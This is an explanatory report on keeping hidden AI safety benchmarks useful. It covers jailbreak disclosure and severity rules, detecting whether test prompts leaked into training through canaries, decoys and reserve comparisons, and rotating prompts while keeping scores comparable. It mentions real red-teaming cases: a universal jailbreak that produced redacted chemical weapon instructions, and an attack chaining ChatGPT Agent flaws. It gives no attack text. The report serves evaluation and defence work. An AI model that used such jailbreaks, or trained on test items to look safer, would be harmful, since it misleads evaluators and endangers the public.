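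In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a software flaw privately, gives the maker time to fix it, and then publishes the details. Anthropic has such a policy for flaws it finds in other organisations' software. It aims to share details with defenders after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or once a patch is out.

This suits AI products when the flaw is in ordinary software. In 2025, CAISI found two such flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with an attack on the AI itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

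Weaknesses in a model can take much longer to repair. CyberScoop reports that government testers found a universal jailbreak so severe that Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard architecture instead of patching it. CSET notes that flaws in machine learning models are often harder to identify precisely than software flaws, but can be easy to exploit. If a developer has blocked only the reported version of a jailbreak, publishing it could help attackers find versions that still work. A custodian could therefore test the repair on variants it has withheld from the developer before it agrees to publication.

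A bigger obstacle is that many companies aren't set up to receive reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. They propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once, and allow a limited period for repairs. It would be modeled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated software vulnerability disclosures since 1988. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which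 tests models for developers, so he has experience with the problem and may have a stake in the proposed solution.

When an attack works on several companies' models, a broad non-disclosure agreement in one company's bounty may prevent the finder from reporting it to the others. A clearinghouse for sharing such attacks would help. But if a custodian gave the clearinghouse every test item that a model failed, the test would soon no longer be hidden, so the custodian needs a rule for deciding which findings are too urgent to withhold.

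### When severity should override secrecy

No custodian of a hidden safety test appears to have published such a rule. Two general severity scales offer a starting point. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes judging a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it works in long conversations and agent tasks, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce it. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity uses similar criteria.

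Neither scale fits a hidden test perfectly. On Anthropic's scale, a technique can score zero for how easily attackers could obtain it if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A custodian could then use its own silence about an attack as a reason to stay silent. It should instead estimate how soon someone else would find the attack. Useful evidence includes the number of people who found it independently, such as the nine who contributed to one of the arena's groups of similar attacks.

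The following criteria are a proposal that adapts these scales to a custodian's position. The custodian should stop waiting when all of these are true:

- The attack reliably gets the system to provide serious help, or take a seriously harmful action, beyond what an attacker could easily achieve by other means.
- People can already use the affected product, or will be able to before the test ends.
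- Someone hostile could plausibly find the attack before the custodian planned to disclose it.

The custodian would then tell every affected developer at once and reveal only what the repair requires. It might start with a description and a new sibling of the attack, then hand over the original if the developer could not reproduce the failure within a day or two. If the attack is exceptionally dangerous, the custodian should hand over the original immediately. A warning is useful even when no quick repair exists, because the developer can restrict access in the meantime.

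Someone other than the custodian and the developer should settle disputes about severity, because the custodian wants to preserve its test and the developer has a reason to call the finding minor. CNAS describes a case from June 2026 in which there was no agreed process. Researchers reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic called potentially narrow. The US government considered it serious enough to bar all foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic cut off public access entirely.

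Reporting severe findings to the developer can also distort later scores. Suppose 20 of 100 attack families succeed against a system, and the custodian discloses the five most dangerous and drops them from the test. The success rate then falls from 20% to 15.8% (15 of 95), even if the developer has fixed nothing. The custodian should also publish the original 20% and state how many families it removed because they were too dangerous to keep secret.

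## Detecting exposure and replacing worn prompts

A hidden test set becomes less hidden each time an evaluator runs it through a developer's interface or reports a failure. To keep the test useful, the custodian has to notice when prompts have reached developers and replace them, along with any secret prompts that have become too easy. Replacing prompts for either reason makes old and new scores harder to compare.

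### Looking for traces of the test

A custodian has four main ways to check for exposure:

| Check | Access it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Marker strings | The model's outputs | Someone removes or rewords the marker before training |
| Search of training data | The developer's data, or its cooperation | Exact matching misses paraphrases |
| Memorisation test | Outputs, and ideally the probabilities the model gives to the prompt's words | A model can recognise a prompt that it cannot recite |
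| Comparison with reserves | Ordinary access and a stock of unused prompts | The two groups differ in difficulty or share templates |

A marker string, or canary, is a long random code that the custodian adds to its test files. Since the code appears nowhere else, a model that can complete it has almost certainly trained on a copy of the files. Marker strings work best for public tests, which developers may download whole. A developer who logs a hidden test gets the prompts one at a time, so the custodian would have to put the code inside the prompts. The developer's staff could then recognise the test and remove the code before training.

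Decoy prompts are harder to spot. Suppose the custodian writes 100 harmless but peculiar requests, mixes 50 into the official test and holds back the other 50. A developer who later trains a model to refuse everything in its log of the test will also teach it to refuse the decoys. If the model refuses 20 of the 50 decoys in the test but only two of the 50 held back, it has probably trained on the test. This method fails if someone reads the logged requests before training and labels the decoys as harmless. AILuminate 1.0 contains no canary data of any kind, according to the checklist in Ghosh and colleagues' appendix.

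Searching the training data is more direct, but it needs the developer's help. Handing over the prompts would expose them, so the custodian might instead send hashes (short fingerprints) of every run of eight words. The developer would hash its own data the same way and report any matches. Like other exact matching, this would miss most paraphrases and all translations. It would also miss any dataset the developer forgot to include.

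A custodian can search the public web for leaked prompts without anyone's help. But typing a hidden prompt into a search engine gives the search company a copy, which is a concern when that company is Google, whose models are being tested. A web search also can't find copies in private logs.

Evaluators can test the model itself for signs that it has memorised a prompt. They can have it continue the prompt or compare how well it predicts the original wording and a paraphrase, as Xu and colleagues did with mathematics problems. Comparing predictions requires probabilities for the words of the prompt, which owners of proprietary models often withhold. Memorisation tests can also miss prompts used in refusal training, because developers often train the model only to write the refusal, not to predict the request. The model may then learn to recognise a request without being able to recite it.

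A match from any of these checks is strong evidence that the test was exposed, but finding no match is only weak evidence that it stayed secret. Angulo and colleagues point out that questioning a closed model cannot show that its training data does not overlap with the test. Their reporting form therefore accepts "unknown", which they consider the truthful entry for many closed models.

### Comparing used prompts with reserves

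The fourth check compares a system's results on prompts its developer could have seen with its results on equally difficult prompts that nobody outside has seen. If the system does better on the first group, exposure has probably inflated its score. This check works without finding a copy of the prompts. MLCommons lists it as adopted and is supposed to add new prompts periodically and compare results on new and old ones, but it does not appear to have published such a comparison.

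Suppose a system has 120 violations on 12,000 used prompts (1.0%) and 180 on 12,000 reserve prompts (1.5%). Together that is 300 violations in 24,000, or 1.25%, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.0125 × 0.9875 × (1/12,000 + 1/12,000)) ≈ 0.00143

The difference of 0.005 is about 3.5 standard errors. If exposure had no effect and the two groups were equally difficult, a gap this large in either direction would occur about once in 2,000 comparisons.

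The reserves may be harder, though. MLCommons drew its practice and official sets at random from one pool, but Ghosh and colleagues do not describe the reserves as a random draw. If the suppliers wrote the reserves later, or MLCommons set aside the odder prompts, a gap could appear without any exposure.

The evaluator can check for this with a control system that cannot have trained on either group of prompts, such as an open model released before the prompts existed. Suppose the control has 600 violations on the used prompts and 720 on the reserves, which suggests that the reserves are 20% harder. We would then expect the system under test to have about 144 violations on the reserves, not 120. The gap between 144 and the observed 180 is about 1.7 standard errors, after allowing for the uncertainty in the control's results.

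Related prompts can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If each group is made up of families of five variants, with the correlation of 0.6 used earlier, the standard error grows by a factor of √3.4, or about 1.8. The original gap is then only 1.9 standard errors.

Similarities between used and reserve prompts have the opposite effect and can hide exposure. Suppose half of the reserves share templates with used prompts, and the developer's training has cut the violation rate on that half to 1.1%. The reserves then produce 156 violations instead of 180, and the gap between the two groups shrinks from 3.5 standard errors to 2.2.

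A large reserve of prompts may contain few new attacks. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports that training on more prompt injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a bigger collection may be the same attack repeated.

The comparison also uses up reserve prompts unless it runs in a sealed environment. Testing only 2,000 of the 12,000 prompts would keep most of them in reserve, but the same difference in rates would then be about two standard errors.

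### Exposure or saturation

A prompt is saturated when nearly every system handles it well, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Exposure and saturation both reduce violations, but an exposed prompt needs to be replaced with a new one of similar difficulty, and a saturated prompt with a harder one.

New prompts of the same kind help to distinguish exposure from saturation. If systems handle the new prompts well too, the old ones are probably saturated, but if they fail, exposure is more likely. The custodian can also look at which systems improved. Exposure should mainly help developers who have received the test or data derived from it, while saturation should also appear in other developers' systems.

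Educational testers watch for gradual changes in individual questions. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (2026) recommends tracking each question's age and difficulty, and suggests a method called CUSUM for spotting a slow drift. CUSUM keeps a running total of small deviations. For a group of safety prompts, the rule could be

C<sub>t</sub> = max(0, C<sub>t−1</sub> + e<sub>t</sub> − x<sub>t</sub> − k)

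where e<sub>t</sub> is the expected number of violations in test t, x<sub>t</sub> is the actual number, and k is an allowance for chance.

Suppose the custodian expects 20 violations from a group of 1,000 prompts, allows three for chance, and sets the alarm to go off when the running total reaches 15. Five tests produce 18, 14, 13, 12 and 11 violations. The running total after each test is 0, 3, 7, 12 and 18, so the fifth test sets off the alarm. No single result is much more than two standard errors below 20, so a custodian looking at one test at a time could easily have missed the trend.

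The expected number is harder to set for AI systems than for students. Students' ability usually changes little from one year to the next, so a question that suddenly becomes easy has probably leaked. But AI developers may make their systems much safer in a few months without any leak. The custodian should therefore base the expected number on how the same systems do on other prompts, and treat the alarm as a reason to investigate.

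### Measuring how much a prompt contributes

MLCommons plans to judge individual prompts with item response theory, the framework behind tests from the SAT to medical licensing exams. In the common two-parameter version, the probability that a system responds safely to a prompt is

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

Here θ (theta) is the system's safety and b is the prompt's difficulty. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the prompt separates safer systems from less safe ones. A system whose safety equals the prompt's difficulty passes half the time.

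The prompt's information is a measure of how precisely one result helps to locate θ:

I(θ) = a² × P(θ) × (1 − P(θ))

The probability of passing changes with θ at a rate of a × P × (1 − P), and the random variance of a single result is P × (1 − P). Dividing the square of the rate by the variance gives the formula.

When a = 1, a prompt that a system passes half the time has an information value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A prompt that it passes 99% of the time has a value of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, or about 1/25 as much. If a system passes each of 12,000 prompts 99% of the time, the test measures its safety level about as precisely as 475 prompts that it passes half the time.

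Discrimination (*a*) matters even more, because doubling it quadruples the information a prompt provides. A value near zero means that safer systems fail about as often as others, possibly because the prompt is ambiguous or the grading is wrong. Replacing that prompt would improve the test even if the prompt had never been exposed.

These quantities are hard to estimate because few AI systems take each test. Suppose 40 systems have taken it, and each has a 99% chance of passing a given prompt. The chance that all 40 pass is 67%, and the results then can't show whether the prompt is fairly easy or extremely easy. Many of the 40 would also be versions of the same few models. MLCommons could get steadier estimates by calculating one difficulty for each family of prompts.

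The formula also gives each system a single safety level, but a chatbot may be strict about weapons and lax about defamation. A separate scale for each of AILuminate's 12 hazards would fit better, though each scale would be based on only 1,000 prompts.

### Rare failures worth testing for

Item information doesn't account for how harmful a failure is, so low information is a poor reason to drop a prompt about catastrophic harm. Suppose a failure on an insult prompt does 1 unit of harm and a failure on a chemical weapons prompt does 1,000. If a system fails on the insult prompt 50% of the time and on the weapons prompt 1% of the time, the expected harm is 0.5 and 10 units respectively. The weapons prompt provides about 1/25 of the information but has 20 times the expected harm.

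A new version of a model can also lose a protection that earlier versions had, as *PsychoSafe*'s model did on XSTest. A custodian that had retired those prompts as too easy would have missed the change.

Sending a prompt once will usually miss a failure that occurs 1% of the time. By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure, either by repeating one prompt or by using many similar ones. The custodian could keep these prompts in a separate group and report severe failures beside the overall violation rate. It could then rotate the rest of the test freely.

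The custodian needs to replace an exposed prompt with a new one on the same danger, however severe that danger is. If the developer may have trained on the exposed prompt, a pass no longer shows how the system handles similar requests.

### MLCommons' stewardship plan

MLCommons calls its plan for maintaining AILuminate the Continuous Prompt Stewardship System. Under this plan, it will replace prompts based on measurements rather than on a fixed schedule. The warning signs include a declining ability to distinguish systems, too many systems scoring near the maximum, and new correlations between prompts. A new correlation could appear if developers had trained on a template that several prompts share.

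Whenever it adds or retires prompts, MLCommons will recalculate the set's coverage of the 12 hazards, range of difficulty and variety of language. It will add any gaps to the instructions for the next round of writing. Without this step, rotation could slowly change what the test measures. For example, weapons prompts might become saturated first, and writers might replace them with prompts on subjects that are easier to write about.

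MLCommons will also record who wrote each prompt, when and how they wrote it, and why MLCommons included it. These records would make it easier to keep related prompts out of the reserve comparison.

MLCommons plans to have qualified people review cases that the automatic grader cannot judge confidently. It argues that other benchmarks tend to include such cases with unreliable scores or quietly drop them, although they often concern the most important boundaries. MLCommons also plans to track the share of prompts for each hazard that qualified people have validated. In version 1.0, individual staff decided case by case when a person should check something.

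The largest change is that MLCommons wants its staff, volunteers from member organisations, authenticated members of the public and hired specialists to replace contracted suppliers as prompt writers. All of them must pass a documented qualification process. The new writers could supply prompts faster, which matters because the reserves could run out quickly. Even if AILuminate has 12,000 English reserve prompts, the most that the earlier estimate of its pool allows, replacing 3,000 official prompts every quarter would use them up in a year.

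Having more writers also means more people could leak prompts. Suppose 300 contributors write 40 official prompts each, and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking their work. There is a 95% chance of at least one leak in a year, but each leak exposes only 40 of the 12,000 prompts. A leak from one of the three original suppliers could have exposed about 4,000. Leaks are no longer limited in this way if contributors can read each other's prompts. Some member organisations also develop the systems being tested, and MLCommons' announcement contains no rule against their employees writing official prompts.

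Much of this is still planned. MLCommons wrote that it was building the first working components "throughout 2026" and that a paper would describe the full technical framework. By early December 2026, it did not appear to have published the paper or announced a rotation based on the new measurements. It already has private administration, approved testing channels and reserve prompts, some of which AVERI used in the August pilot. MLCommons made a much looser commitment earlier in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, where it expects to add or replace prompts "from time to time" and to note the changes in each release.

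### Who scored AILuminate's longevity

To show why benchmarks need this maintenance, MLCommons cites longevity scores from BenchRisk, a benchmark rating system that it calls independent. MLCommons reports a median of 5 for 26 benchmarks and a score of 75 for AILuminate, on a scale of 0 to 100. The published scores, which are rounded, give a median of 5.5.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu et al., 2025) describes BenchRisk, which lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 countermeasures. Each failure starts with a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood of 1, and countermeasures reduce either or both. For example, letting developers run a test without limit has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate does not offer tests on demand, which cuts the likelihood to 0.3 and the risk from 0.8 to 0.24, so it earns the difference of 0.56 points. These numbers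 come from expert judgment. A longevity score of 75 therefore means that a benchmark has adopted many protective practices, but it does not measure how long the benchmark lasts.

BenchRisk is not independent of AILuminate. Six of its 11 authors also appear on the AILuminate paper. MLCommons lists BenchRisk's lead author, Sean McGregor, as one of the leaders of its work on agents, and McGregor also works at AVERI. The checklist in AILuminate's appendix was an early version of BenchRisk's questionnaire. AILuminate's authors apparently entered its score themselves before BenchRisk's authors confirmed it. BenchRisk relies on benchmark authors' statements without requiring evidence.

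Even so, AILuminate's lead is plausible. It keeps its official prompts and grader secret, while most of the other benchmarks publish their data so that researchers can reproduce results. BenchRisk also gave low longevity scores to two other benchmarks that some of its authors had helped write. BBQ, a test of social bias, got 0, and AILuminate's predecessor got 21.

There is less evidence that a high longevity score predicts a long useful life. McGregor and colleagues could compare progress on only seven benchmarks, which they consider far too few for a conclusion. AI systems' scores rose most slowly on the private version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test, which had the second-highest longevity score, 52. AI systems eventually mastered the original ARC challenge too, because better protection against exposure does not prevent saturation.

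### Keeping scores comparable across versions

Replacing easy prompts with harder ones can make an unchanged system look less safe. Suppose a system has 120 violations in 12,000 prompts, a rate of 1.0%, and all of them come from one half of the set. If the custodian replaces the other half with prompts on which the system fails 4% of the time, that adds 240 violations and raises the rate to 3.0%.

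AILuminate's rules tie every official score to a version of the test. Developers must state the version when they publish a result and label results from retired versions as obsolete. This prevents some misleading comparisons, but a buyer still can't tell whether this year's product is safer than last year's.

The usual solution in educational testing is to keep some questions, called anchors, in both versions. If two systems do equally well on the anchors but one does worse on the rest of its test, the rest of that test is probably harder. Item response theory makes the adjustment more exact. Adding the same constant to every θ and every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so each version's scale has an arbitrary zero. The anchors supply the missing constant:

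c = (average anchor difficulty in the old version) − (average anchor difficulty in the new version)

If the anchors average 1.2 on the old scale and 0.7 on the new one, the custodian adds 0.5 to every new safety level. This simple adjustment assumes that discrimination has the same scale in both versions.

Anchors wear out fastest because the custodian keeps reusing them. If the custodian tests 20 systems with each version, a prompt used in one version is sent out 20 times, while an anchor used in five is sent out 100 times. A worn anchor distorts the scores for the whole test. Suppose exposure makes the average difficulty of the anchors above look like 0.3 in the new version instead of 0.7. The custodian will add 0.9 instead of 0.5, so every system will seem safer by 0.4. For a prompt with a discrimination of 1, a true violation rate of 3.0% would look like about 2.0%.

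The custodian can look for anchors that have become easier relative to the others and drop them. This catches a few leaks but fails if all the anchors leaked together. The custodian can also use each anchor for only two versions, so that versions 1 and 2 share one group and versions 2 and 3 share another. Errors then build up along the chain of versions. If each link between versions has a standard error of 0.1 and the errors are independent, four links have a combined standard error of 0.2.

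Open models can do the same job without any shared prompts. An evaluator could keep exact copies of several open models on its own machines and run every version of the test on them. These copies cannot learn from the prompts. But old models may fail for different reasons than new ones, so they are a less reliable guide to how difficult a prompt is for the safest current systems.

AILuminate's reference models already provide some of this comparability. If harder prompts raise a system's rate from 1.0% to 3.0% and the reference rate from 2.0% to 6.0%, the ratio is still 0.5 and the grade is still Very Good. This comparability is lost when MLCommons chooses new reference models. It also does not extend to the Excellent grade, which has a fixed limit of 0.1% and is therefore harder to earn with harder prompts. MLCommons' stewardship announcement does not mention anchors.

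### Quarterly competitions

To keep Gray Swan's test current, Dziemian and colleagues said they would try to repeat the 2026 Indirect Prompt Injection Arena every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. They argue that fixed security tests keep using outdated attacks developed against models that few people still use.

A new competition replaces far more of the test than rotation does, and it finds attacks that work on current models. It can also be fairly cheap. The first competition had a prize pool of $40,000 and produced 2,679 benchmark attacks, or about $15 in prizes per attack, excluding staff and computing costs. However, participants may reuse their favourite templates from the previous round, so attacks in new scenarios can still resemble ones that developers have trained on.

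Scores from successive competitions are also hard to compare because the scenarios, models and attackers all change. Gray Swan could include one unchanged open model in every round, or rerun a fixed group of old attacks alongside the new ones. If only the old attacks succeeded less often, that would suggest developers had learned those attacks, while a drop in the success rates of both old and new attacks would be better evidence of general improvement.

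Gray Swan seems to have roughly kept to its schedule. The arena rounds that Reflection lists continue until August 2026, and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported a new version in October. It is less clear whether the rounds between April and August were full public competitions with new scenarios. Gray Swan also does not appear to have published a new edition of the benchmark each quarter.

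A fixed schedule replaces some prompts that still work well, but waiting for measurements means using some that have already worn out. For example, with 12,000 used prompts, 12,000 reserves and a true violation rate of 1%, exposure would have to remove about a quarter of the violations on the used prompts before the gap between the two sets' violation rates reached two standard errors. A custodian could combine the two approaches by limiting how many developers may receive each prompt and retiring it sooner if the measurements show wear.
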